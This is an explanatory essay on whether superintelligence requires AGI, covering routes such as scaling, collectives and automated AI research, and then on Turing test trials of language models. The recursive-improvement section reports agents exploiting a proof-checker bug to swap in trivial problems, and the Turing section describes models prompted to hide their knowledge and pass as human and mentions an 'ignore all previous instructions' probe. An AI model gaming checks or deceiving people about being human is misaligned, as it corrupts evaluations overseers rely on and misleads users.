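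One objection is that a system could keep getting better at programming without getting better at other skills, such as resolving disputes. Chalmers replies that it is enough for programming ability to go along with the ability to *create* systems that have those skills. An AI that is very good at designing other AIs but bad at resolving disputes could still build a system that resolves them well. This is the best theoretical reason to think that AI could reach superintelligence from a narrow starting point.

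However, Chalmers was not confident that the starting point could be very narrow. He wrote that AI systems with deliberately limited abilities might not be feasible, because the best path to intelligence might be through general intelligence. He also expected any intelligence explosion involving such systems to be correspondingly limited.

### DeepMind's four routes

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence. These can run at the same time, and progress on one can speed up the others.

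| Route | How it would work | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Developers use more computing power, more data and larger models | Whether greater scale keeps adding abilities or returns diminish |
| New paradigms | Researchers find fundamentally different ways to build AI | New methods, and the problems they bring, are very hard to predict |
| Collectives | Many AGI agents divide up problems, as people do in companies | How new abilities emerge when many agents interact |
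| Recursive improvement | AI speeds up the research that produces better AI | Whether progress explodes, fades out or does something in between |

They list seven frictions for the transition as a whole, including the abstraction barrier. Most of the rest affect some routes more than others. Scaling is the route most exposed to shortages. High-quality text may run out later this decade, and developers may be unable to keep increasing spending, energy and chip production. AI systems can generate more training data, but repeatedly training models on their own unfiltered output can make them worse. Developers may be able to solve this by spending computing power on improving the output before training on it, or by having the systems learn in simulations.

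New paradigms matter most if today's approach cannot reach AGI. In that case, AI short of AGI may still help researchers find a replacement.

A collective may gain little if its members are too similar. Human organisations seem to benefit both from working in parallel and from having members with different expertise, and it is unclear how far copies of one model can provide that range of expertise. Agents in a group can also persuade one another of false claims.

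Recursive improvement can be slowed because research gets harder and experiments take time however fast the researcher thinks. It also needs a reliable way to tell whether a new system is better than the last. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group, though some agents publicly objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. If developers had used that checker's results to decide which agents to copy, they would have selected for cheating.

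The seventh friction, a deliberate slowdown by governments or companies, could affect any of the routes.

Genewein and colleagues start from AGI because they want to know what might come after it, so their starting point is not evidence that superintelligence requires AGI. Developers are already scaling up systems that many people do not regard as AGI. AI also helps write research code and design chips, which are weak forms of recursive improvement.

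Some of these loops involve nothing like a researcher. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess, Go and shogi by playing games against itself and learning from them, without changing its underlying design. That worked because the rules of a game determine exactly who has won. AlphaZero stayed narrow, so a loop that improves one ability does not necessarily produce a system with many.

### A superhuman AI researcher builds the general system

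The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, measures progress by two milestones defined without reference to AGI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the first, superhuman AI researcher (SAR), as reached roughly when a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The second is top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. The group forecasts when each will arrive, partly from estimates of how much AI already speeds up AI research.

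In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes a route in which a SAR can "narrowly take over AI research". The company that has it can then use it to build better AI, and TED-AI or superintelligence quickly follows. The SAR does not need to be able to practise law or run a school itself, as long as it can design a successor that can.

TED-AI is well above AGI, but it could still fall short of superintelligence in DeepMind's sense, because it might not outperform large groups of experts. A SAR need not be an AGI, because its definition sets a standard only for AI research. Mowshowitz sometimes uses "superintelligence" to include a SAR, but a system that met only this definition would be superhuman in a single domain.

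### Is a superhuman researcher already close to AGI?

AI research can come first in any interesting sense only if a system can do it without already having most of the abilities of AGI. The definition of a SAR makes this hard, because the company no longer has human researchers to fill the gaps. The system has to choose which ideas to pursue, plan experiments that may last for weeks, notice when an exciting result is really a bug, and learn from results that nobody had when it was trained. People often deny that current systems are AGI because those systems are weak at these things.

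A SAR would therefore probably exceed the median person at reasoning, planning, learning and monitoring its own mistakes. It might be poor at understanding people, which is one of the ten faculties that Burnell and colleagues propose to test. If so, it would not be AGI under a definition that requires median performance on all ten, but it probably would be under one that requires median performance on most cognitive tasks.

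The best argument on the other side is that research can be divided into separate tasks. In his 2019 report on AI services, the technology researcher Eric Drexler observes that training algorithms, benchmarks, network architectures and chips are separate technical problems, and that none of them requires universal competence. A company might automate each with a different system without ever having one system that could do all of a scientist's work.

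Running many copies of an AI system could also make up for some lack of judgement. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in ten of a good human researcher's ideas works, but only one in forty of the system's. A company using the system would need about four times as many experiments for each success. It could easily run enough copies to think of them, but if large training runs are the main expense, it would also have to pay for four times as many of those, however cheap the copies are. The system therefore needs better judgement when experiments cost more.

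Human researchers can also supply the judgement. In 2019 Drexler expected AI research to depend on human insight for some time, but he argued that automating even narrow parts of that research could greatly speed up the testing of people's ideas. Developers could then approach superintelligence with systems well below the level of a SAR, but the human share of the work would limit their speed. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go at most ten times faster.

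This makes the research-first route plausible, but less of a shortcut than "narrowly take over" suggests. A true SAR would have many of the hardest parts of AGI, and would lack mainly the knowledge and skills that its designers had little reason to give it. AI that only assists human researchers can be much narrower, and it might still help them build a system that reaches AGI and superintelligence in quick succession.

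### Many specialised systems instead of one

In Drexler (2019), *Reframing Superintelligence*, the alternative to a single general system is "comprehensive AI services". A service is a task that a system performs for a client, who may be a person or another program. Drexler's argument has three steps:

1. Assume that advances in AI will allow people to automate and speed up every human task, a little at a time.
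2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
3. So advances in AI will allow people to automate and speed up all of AI research as well.

The first step assumes a great deal, and anyone who doubts that AI can ever do some kinds of work will reject it. But if it is true, improvement can become recursive without any system rewriting itself, because better tools help developers make better tools. Drexler thinks this process could produce general agents that transform themselves, but he sees no natural role for them as parts of it. He also thinks they would be harder to build, because putting every research ability into one autonomous system adds engineering problems without a compensating advantage.

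Drexler defines general intelligence as the ability to develop new capabilities. A collection of AI services can have this ability if it includes services that develop new ones. Suppose a client wants an AI system that designs water filters. One service interprets the request and asks for clarification. Another proposes a way to build the system, and others train it, test it and monitor it in use. The finished system can design water filters but can't build AI systems.

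Drexler notes that AI developers routinely separate learning from skill, although people tend to picture intelligence as both together because the two are closely connected in humans. For example, a developer can collect experience from a whole fleet of self-driving cars, train an improved version centrally and send it to every car. The system as a whole learns, even though the software in each car stays fixed between updates.

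A narrow service can still need very broad knowledge. In Drexler's example, a superhuman translator would need knowledge of chemistry to translate a chemistry book well, and of human motives to translate a novel, even though its only task would be translation.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, and Thomas Larsen have also argued that many narrow AIs could behave like one. Genewein and colleagues describe something similar for groups of AGI agents, such as a fully automated company that might have goals none of its members has. Such a group could be designed deliberately or emerge from a market in which agents buy services from one another. If groups of narrower systems can also have goals that none of their members has, keeping each system narrow would not guarantee that the group remains a passive set of tools.

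### Does a complete group count as general?

Drexler's own answer is largely yes. In his 2018 talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, he said that the C in CAIS (comprehensive AI services) "does the work of the G in AGI". He avoided the term AGI because people take it to mean an agent. He therefore argued that superintelligence does not require a general *agent*, which is a weaker claim than that it does not require general ability. Genewein and colleagues also allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances working together. A group that counts as one system when judged for superintelligence should also count as one when judged for AGI.

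A group of narrow systems that covers only some tasks would not be AGI, let alone superintelligence. AlphaFold, a chess engine and a translation program, for example, would together leave out most tasks. Adding more programs would cover more tasks, but the group would also need a way to handle tasks nobody had anticipated. This is why the service that develops new services is so important to Drexler's proposal.

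A person or an AI system also has to coordinate the group. To design a new vaccine and get it to patients, the coordinator has to divide the work among systems for biology, manufacturing, trial design and regulation, and notice when one system's answer makes another's plan impossible. If people do this, the group is a very good set of tools whose speed and quality depend on its users. If an AI system does it, that system has to understand every field well enough to assign the right tasks and recognise a bad answer. It need not be the best in any field, but it starts to resemble the general system that the group was meant to make unnecessary. Drexler argues that services can coordinate other services, so several narrower systems might share this job, but together they would still need the same amount of general ability.

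AI now speeds up AI research a little at a time, as Drexler expected. But in 2018 he also doubted that it made sense to train one system on everything, asking what single reward could teach it organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the control of a tennis-playing robot. Developers found a workable answer for the first two by training large models to predict text and then training them further. According to Genewein and colleagues, much of the specialisation in today's groups of agents is superficial, because developers give one general model different instructions. These groups often gain more from working in parallel than from specialising. Groups of AI agents are now usually made up of fairly general systems, so the idea that narrow systems will come first fits current practice poorly, though this could change if specialised systems turn out to be much cheaper.

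### Thorstad's objections to an intelligence explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad is willing to suppose that AI may approach human intelligence, but in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) he argues that there is too little reason to expect AI to improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. If he is right, both AGI and a SAR could arrive without superintelligence soon following.

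Thorstad first argues that sustained accelerating growth is rare, so predicting it requires strong evidence. A famous 1960 model extended the accelerating growth of the world's population and predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026. Instead, growth slowed, and the projections he cites have the population levelling off at around 11 billion. Likewise, early acceleration in AI research would not show that the acceleration will last.

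Thorstad's most important objection is that good ideas become harder to find. Each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to over forty drugs approved in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell by a factor of eighteen, and chips kept improving at the same rate only because the industry put far more money and labour into research.

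Genewein and colleagues cite Thorstad and accept that sustained hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising, is a strong assumption. But they draw a more optimistic conclusion from the same semiconductor figures. Training eighteen times as many human researchers takes many years, whereas a company could run eighteen times as many artificial ones within hours by taking computing power away from other uses. If effective computing power grows tenfold a year, it could do so at no extra cost after about fifteen months. Thorstad anticipates part of this reply, arguing that discoveries run out because of the nature of the problem, whoever is looking for them. Both points can be true. The outcome depends on whether the supply of artificial researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the work, which nobody can determine from the theory alone. Genewein and colleagues' argument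 also covers only the thinking that goes into research, not the experiments.

Thorstad's next two objections concern bottlenecks and physical constraints. An algorithm's slowest parts limit its speed, so if the parts that take nine-tenths of its running time become instantaneous and the rest stay the same, it runs only ten times faster. Physically, chip factories and power plants take time to build, and the transistors in the best chips are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. These are good reasons to expect an explosion to slow down eventually, but they are less reassuring about the near term, because research that went ten times faster would fit a decade of progress into a year.

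Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors in the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

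But whether a gain looks linear depends on the scale. In chess's Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much. A program that gains 400 points every few years is improving linearly in Elo, but the ratio of its expected score to a fixed opponent's grows exponentially. Chalmers had conceded that an argument that works on one scale of intelligence will fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. This weakens Thorstad's evidence, but it also means that nobody can establish an intelligence explosion by choosing a convenient scale. Both sides need to say what the more intelligent system would be able to do.

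Thorstad's most persuasive argument is about the evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing the computer pioneer Alan Turing with an average person. He says a relatively small difference in their design abilities led to a huge difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. The example is also about design ability rather than intelligence, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but could not have done what he did. One example cannot show that returns will hold up over dozens of generations.

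Thorstad makes a similar criticism of Bostrom, who argued that AI will improve quickly if developers apply a lot of skilled effort while further improvement remains easy. Thorstad finds several of Bostrom's examples plausible, including that the first simulation of a human brain would probably be easy to improve for a while. But he sees no reason to think that such improvements would continue long enough to produce superintelligence, and notes that Bostrom also expects diminishing returns.

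How much these objections matter depends on how much improvement superintelligence requires. Thorstad argues against growth of many orders of magnitude, but he allows that diminishing returns may not be a severe problem for research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Chalmers's argument likewise needs proportionality to hold only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. If an AI system is far above human level at most things when it becomes AGI, it might need only a moderate further improvement to outperform large groups of experts. It would need a much larger one to exceed the most intelligent human by as much as that person exceeds a mouse. Thorstad's case is strong against a rapid rise to the second level and considerably weaker against a rise to the first. Scaling and collectives might also reach the first level without an intelligence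 explosion.

### How much warning each route would give

In the standard sequence, AGI would serve as a warning, because people would see a machine that could do most of what they can do and would know that something more capable might follow. Chalmers's "soon after" allows decades for each step, but he also thought a few years would be reasonable. The warning would be less useful if people were still arguing about whether the machine was AGI when its successor arrived.

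A SAR could give the public less notice. A company might use it internally for months while its products still failed at ordinary tasks, and outsiders judging by those products could reasonably conclude that even AGI was some way off. They would learn more from knowing how much of the company's research ran without people. Drexler treats the automation of AI research as a leading indicator of faster progress. However, there might be no single day on which to warn the public. Mowshowitz thinks recursive self-improvement will not begin at one fixed moment, although it will still make sense to speak of a point at which it has clearly begun in earnest.

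So superintelligence could arrive before people had recognised any system as AGI, even though the system would meet the definition of AGI on the way. Its developers might discover that it was both AGI and superintelligent in the same round of tests, particularly if a SAR designed a successor to remove several of its own weaknesses at once.

As a collection of AI services grew, people would see many small warnings but no obvious final one. Drexler expects people to gain a lot of experience with AI systems that misbehave in troublesome but not catastrophic ways. He also thinks that familiar harms such as misuse and economic disruption could come sooner than expected. Different companies might own the services, and none would necessarily be responsible for checking what the whole collection could do. An evaluator who tested the services one at a time might find only narrow systems, even if together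 they could already outperform any group of human experts.

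## Experiments: what the Turing test has shown

The Turing test is the best-known proposal for deciding whether a machine has reached human-level intelligence. Several AI systems have passed versions of it, but people still disagree about AGI much as they did before, and many do not regard those systems as general.

### Turing's game and his forecast

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" as a clearer substitute for the question "Can machines think?" He started from a parlour game in which a man and a woman sit in another room and answer an interrogator's written questions. The man pretends to be the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then imagined a machine taking the man's part, and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

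Most researchers now leave out the man and the woman. In a three-party Turing test, a judge talks with a human and a machine at once and must say which is the human. In a two-party test, the judge talks with only one partner and must say whether it is a human or a machine. Turing suggested something like the two-party version in 1952, with a jury instead of a single judge.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, around 2000, an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. Many people have since treated this as the pass mark, so that a machine passes if it fools 30% of its judges. But Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) note in *Who are you?* that the forecast was separate from Turing's criterion, which was the comparison with the original game.

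Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) ran Turing's original game in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*. Of 37 interrogators, 16 (43%) identified the man correctly, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. To meet Turing's criterion, a machine must therefore also reduce judges to guessing, which is much harder than fooling 30% of them. In 1952 Turing said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine passed.

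### Early claims to have passed

The first programs credited with passing the Turing test played characters with an excuse for bad conversation. PARRY, written by the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, imitated a patient with paranoia. In 1972, Colby and his colleagues asked physicians to read transcripts and judge whether each came from a human patient or the program, and the physicians were right only about half the time. But physicians expect a paranoid patient to dodge questions or suddenly change the subject, and those who read the transcripts could not ask questions of their own.

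Eugene Goostman was a chatbot that played a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. At a competition in London in 2014, it convinced 33% of the judges that it was human, according to *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023). The organisers announced that it had passed the Turing test. They used the 30% figure from Turing's forecast as the pass mark, which Temtsin and colleagues call a misinterpretation of the forecast. The judges may have forgiven odd answers and gaps in knowledge because they thought they were talking to a child writing in a foreign language.

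The Loebner Prize, an annual contest for humanlike chatbots, ran from 1991 to 2019, and no program was ever declared to have passed, even though the contest was not demanding. *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) lists the usual complaints, including untrained judges who decided quickly and programs that relied on gimmicks.

### Two-party trials of language models

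Large language models, which learn to produce text from huge amounts of human writing, changed this quickly. In 2023 Jannai and colleagues, at the company AI21 Labs, released an online game that more than 1.5 million people played in its first month. Each player chatted for two minutes with a stranger or with one of many AI characters. Players who talked to an AI identified it 60% of the time, which is within Turing's 70%, although he had allowed five minutes. The game was fairly easy for the AI, because messages were limited to 100 characters, each side usually sent only four or five, and some human players pretended to be bots for fun. Players who remarked on spelling did worse than average, at about 55%, because the developers had told many of the AI characters to make mistakes.

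Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, have run the most careful series of trials. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports a public online trial in which judges took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a human in 49.7% of games when it had the best of several sets of instructions. They took real people for human in 66%. For comparison, the trial included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules and understands nothing. Judges took ELIZA for a human in 22% of games, slightly more than the 20% for GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model.

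*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports a controlled trial with 500 paid participants and five-minute conversations. Judges thought GPT-4 was human 54% of the time, compared with 50% for GPT-3.5, 22% for ELIZA and 67% for real people. Jones and Bergen concluded that GPT-4 had passed, because judges could not identify it as a machine more often than chance.

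This conclusion depends on treating 50% as the pass mark, which is questionable in a two-party test. A machine can score 50% because judges are unsure and say "human" about half the time. In this trial, judges said "human" significantly more often about real people than about GPT-4, so they noticed some difference. A three-party test is better in this respect because the judge knows that exactly one of the two partners is human and can compare them directly.

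Judges also do worse when they cannot ask questions. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), new judges read transcripts of earlier games and judged the best version of GPT-4 to be human more often than they did the real people.

### The three-party trial

Jones and Bergen then ran a three-party trial. They preregistered it by filing their hypotheses before they collected the data. They released the results in 2025 as *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published an expanded version in May 2026.

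For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 undergraduates at their university and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human whom the judge had to find. The judge saw the two conversations side by side and had up to five minutes. Across the 1,023 games, the median conversation was eight messages long.

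Each language model received written instructions, called a prompt. The basic prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also gave the rules of the game and some recent news. The persona prompt added an instruction to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

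| System | All games | Undergraduate judges | Prolific judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

A judge who cannot tell the machine from the person should pick the machine half the time. With the persona prompt, both groups of judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 significantly more often than that, and the Prolific group did the same with Meta's LLaMa-3.1. Without the persona, both models were picked less than 40% of the time overall, and the undergraduates could reliably tell them from people. ELIZA's low score shows that judges were not all guessing, because ELIZA would then also have scored 50%.

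Rahimov and colleagues think it should be impossible for a machine to appear more human than a human. They take the result of an earlier trial, in which judges were right less than half the time, as a sign that something was wrong with the experiment. Jones and Bergen reply that judges compare each partner with their own idea of how humans and AI systems behave, and a model can fit that idea better than a real person does. They add that the human participants might have done better if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old. Both sides may be partly right. A score of 73% means that judges detected a difference between GPT-4.5 and people but misinterpreted it.

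### How the judges decided

The judges rarely tested intelligence. In 61% of games they made small talk about the other party's day or job, and in 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. (A judge could do several of these in one game.) When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned writing style, such as a typo, and then how smoothly the conversation had gone, though some said they just had a feeling.

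The judges' favourite questions were not the most effective. Asking about the weather or human experiences worked worst, perhaps because language models are trained on so many descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind. Judges did best when they typed nonsense or tried a trick such as telling the other party to ignore all previous instructions. Few judges did this, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Judges also tended to be right when they chose one party as the human because it didn't know something, so a machine now has to hide much of its knowledge to pass.

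Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the trial with 205 new participants and conversations of exactly 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Judges picked GPT-5 over the human in 59% of games, LLaMa-3.1 in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. LLaMa's score was the same as in the five-minute trial, although the conversations were nearly three times as long, with a median of 22 messages.

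### Trials in which judges identified the machine

Machines have not passed every trial. Temtsin and colleagues tried to follow Turing's instructions as closely as possible. They brought participants into a laboratory at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, had them practise, excluded people with relevant expertise and set no time limit. Of the 37 judges, 36 correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo as the machine.

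Temtsin and colleagues suggest that earlier trials reached a different result because they stopped after five minutes, whereas their own judges took about 14 minutes on average. This explanation is not convincing, because the length of a game did not predict whether their judges were right, though very few games were short enough to test this well. Jones and Bergen's judges also did no better with 15 minutes than with five.

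The prompt is a more likely cause. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to be a student, but also to answer "in formal language" in at most two sentences and seldom to ask a question. Jones and Bergen's judges treated informality as a sign of being human, so formal answers probably helped the judges identify the machine. GPT-4-Turbo was also older than GPT-4.5, and Temtsin and colleagues chose it partly because it cost less than GPT-4. Their trial does show that the claim "language models pass the Turing test" is too general, since only some models pass, with some prompts and some judges.

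Rahimov and colleagues gave a very small version of Llama an easy test and a harder one. The model had about one billion parameters (adjustable numbers), compared with 405 billion in the LLaMa-3.1 that Jones and Bergen tested. In the easy test, each judge chatted with the model for two minutes before saying whether it was human. In the harder one, judges talked to the model and a person side by side for five minutes, had to pass a quiz on the instructions, and earned a bonus for being right. With a persona prompt, judges identified the model 44% of the time in the easy test and 71% in the harder one. Without a persona, the figures were 68% and 93%.

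The samples were small, with between 29 and 41 judges each, and the two tests differed in too many ways to tell which change helped. The comparison still shows how much a pass depends on the rules. Rahimov and colleagues also mention a WhatsApp trial in which judges identified ChatGPT-4 in nine games out of ten. None of these three trials used a model as good at conversation as GPT-4.5.

### Later trials in other settings

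The most informative replication so far is in Finnish. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected judges to win and preregistered that prediction. Language models are trained on much less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. The researchers ran 36 three-party games in May 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 games, wrong in 16, and too unsure to count in the other three.

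With only 36 games, the result is compatible with judges being right anywhere from about a third to about two thirds of the time, which rules out anything like the 97% in New Zealand. Judges asked only about five questions each on average, so the test may not have been much stricter than Jones and Bergen's, even though the games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. The prompt also included the length of the human's answer so that the model could match it, which removed one possible clue.

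Colloquial Finnish misled the judges, who explicitly treated it as a sign of a human in 23 cases and were right in two. Segersven and Henttonen note that language had been the most reliable way to catch an impostor in earlier imitation games between groups of people.

By 2026, at least one model could largely work out for itself how to pass the Turing test. In UC San Diego's account of the earlier research, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that models can appear humanlike but may be less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like". In the Finnish trial, however, the model wrote its own persona. The researchers described the experiment and asked it for a suitable prompt, and it proposed a young Finnish adult who wrote briefly, forgot details and was sometimes evasive. The researchers added only the instruction about length.

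Results for other kinds of conversation are more mixed:

- **Speech.** In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people who judged spoken dialogues were right about 73% of the time, so voices still give machines away more often than text does.
- **Group discussions.** Participants in *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) mistook AI-written discussions among several people for real ones in 39% of cases.
- **Imitating a particular person.** Wellyanto and colleagues built a system to imitate one of themselves, using ten years of his or her messages. The author's friends and colleagues preferred the system to a human impersonator in 7 rounds of 10, but picked the real author over the system in 13 of 20. Neither result differs significantly from chance.

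### Why a pass is weak evidence of generality

Passing the Turing test would be good evidence of AGI if it required a system to be as broadly capable as a typical person, but the scores suggest that it doesn't.

Judges chose ELIZA as the human in 23% of games and GPT-4o in 21%, even though GPT-4o can translate, write programs and answer exam questions in dozens of subjects and ELIZA can do none of this. Some judges picked ELIZA because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI. GPT-4o did badly largely because it had no persona. In an earlier two-party trial that Jones and Bergen cite, GPT-4o with a persona passed for human 77% of the time.

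The same pattern appears with GPT-4.5. Without a persona, it scored 13 points more than a program from the 1960s. Adding the persona raised its score by another 37 points without giving it any new ability to reason, plan or learn. In the 2024 trial, GPT-4 had a similar prompt, with instructions to make spelling mistakes and not to know too much, especially about languages and mathematics. The test is a poor measure of a system's abilities because a system can pass by hiding them.

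Jones and Bergen do not think this makes the pass meaningless, because every AI system needs some instructions and developers could train a model to behave this way without a prompt. They also point out that tricks of style cannot be the whole explanation, since in a three-party test the machine has to seem more human than a real person in half of the games. That is a fair argument that the models are good at conversation, but AGI requires most of the things people can do, and conversation is only one of them.

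A machine may also pass because the judges are poor. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons a judge might fail to tell human from machine text. The texts may be alike, in which case nobody could do better, or they may differ in ways the judge misses. Zhao and colleagues collected correct answers to questions about short stories involving lies, irony and misunderstandings, some written by people and some by GPT-5. They showed 1,920 people one pair each and asked which was which. They also trained a simple statistical classifier on features such as punctuation, typos and length.

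The classifier was right 92.5% of the time. People did only slightly better than chance, especially when they had to pick the human's answer. Many of them still looked at length, which had distinguished the older GPT-4 from people but no longer distinguished GPT-5. GPT-5 was a much better judge than the people were. So human judges can fail even when the text contains the evidence they need. This experiment used short written answers instead of live chat, and nobody had told GPT-5 to imitate a human, so the exact figures may not apply to live Turing tests.

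#### Block's machine

In his 1981 paper "Psychologism and Behaviorism", the philosopher Ned Block gave the classic argument that no conversation test can prove intelligence. He imagined programmers writing down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour and storing them all in a machine. Each time the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and sends the next line. It would converse as well as the programmers could and pass the test. But it only looks up replies, and Block concluded that it would be no more intelligent than a toaster. Intelligence must therefore depend partly on how a system produces its answers.

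Nobody could build Block's machine, because there are far too many possible conversations. Block did not think this mattered, since he was attacking the idea that intelligence consists of good conversation. But it matters a great deal for whether AGI is near, because it means GPT-4.5 cannot be such a machine. His argument is still useful for the more modest point that two systems can give equally good answers in a conversation while differing greatly in what else they can do.

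#### French's seagulls

In "Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test" (1990), the cognitive scientist Robert French argued that the test could detect human intelligence but not intelligence in general. He compared the test to one for flight, devised on an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. The islanders' philosophers decide that something can fly only if nobody can tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters and bats would fail this test, although they fly.

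He also expected the test to be almost impossible to pass. A judge could ask how good some invented word would be as the name of a breakfast cereal or a film star. People's answers depend on the many associations they have formed over a lifetime, and French argued that a machine that had not lived a human life would give itself away. The trials have not confirmed this, but their judges hardly ever asked such questions, so the results do not show whether models would answer them as people do. Models may have picked up many of these associations from text.

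Jones and Bergen reach a conclusion similar to French's first point. They suggest that the test now measures how humanlike a machine is, since intelligence alone no longer makes it convincing. The test therefore has almost no bearing on superintelligence. To pass, a machine must be indistinguishable from a person, so a system that could outperform large groups of experts would have to hide that ability. It could not be distinguished by its score from a system that was merely good at chatting.

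### The case for a longer and harder test

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber defended the test against Block in "The Turing Test as Interactive Proof" (2007). He compared it to a method that computer scientists use to check claims by asking unpredictable questions. Someone who is bluffing might answer one question correctly by luck, but is very unlikely to do so for a long series of them. The proof is only statistical, but asking more questions can make the remaining doubt as small as one likes.

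Rough arithmetic shows that Jones and Bergen's 15-minute trial rules out memorised conversations much more firmly than their five-minute one. Suppose a judge always has 1,000 sensible things to say next, which is surely too few. Block's machine needs a stored reply for every sequence of messages the judge might send. After four messages, about as many as a judge typically sent in the five-minute trial, that is 1,000⁴, or a trillion replies, which would fit in a data centre. After 11, which was typical of the 15-minute trial, it is about 10³³, far more than all the world's computers could hold. After 27 it is 10⁸¹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

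A machine that passes a long test must be producing its replies with a method much more compact than a list of replies. Shieber considers this good evidence of intelligence. It is weaker evidence of AGI, because a system could have a compact, flexible method for conversation and still be unable to learn an unfamiliar job over several weeks. Whether the test reveals such a weakness depends on what the judge asks and how long the test lasts.

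In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, on much stricter terms than those of any trial described above. Kapor thought too much of human intelligence depends on having a body and emotions for a machine to pass. Under the bet's rules, each of three judges interviews the computer and three humans by text, spending two hours with each. The computer must convince at least two of the judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as those of two of the three humans.

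Two-hour interviews would give judges time to return to earlier answers, teach the candidate something new and see whether it had learned. The main weakness of these rules is the use of only three judges. If a machine had a 30% chance of fooling each judge independently, it would have about a 22% chance of fooling at least two. The ranking makes a lucky pass less likely, but a better test would keep the long interviews and use more judges.

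Rahimov and colleagues would go further by asking experienced judges to set practical tasks, such as building a website or placing an order online. They suggest that the human might be a specialist, and that both candidates might use the internet and other AI systems. Although they do not emphasise this, if the human can also use AI, a fast and knowledgeable answer no longer identifies the machine. The machine then has less reason to hide what it can do, so the test would depend more on ability and less on acting.

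There is some evidence that specialised questions help judges spot the machine. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. It is less clear that general knowledge of AI helps. People who knew more about language models were better at spotting them in Jones and Bergen's public trial of 2023, but not in their later trials. Nobody in these later trials trained judges and gave them feedback, which would be the obvious next step.

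A pass under conditions like these would be much more impressive than any so far. But as the tasks became more varied, the test would become more like a set of benchmarks that a human also takes for comparison.

### How much a pass should raise the probability of AGI

An example with invented figures shows how the same result can be strong or weak evidence. Suppose that before the test, a system has a 10% chance of being general, and that general systems pass 90% of the time. How much a pass should change one's mind then depends on how often *non-general* systems pass. Imagine 1,000 systems, of which 100 are general:

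| | If 5% of non-general systems pass | If 70% of non-general systems pass |
|---|---|---|
| General systems that pass | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Non-general systems that pass | 45 of 900 | 630 of 900 |
| Chance that a system that passed is general | 90 ÷ 135 = 67% | 90 ÷ 720 = 12.5% |

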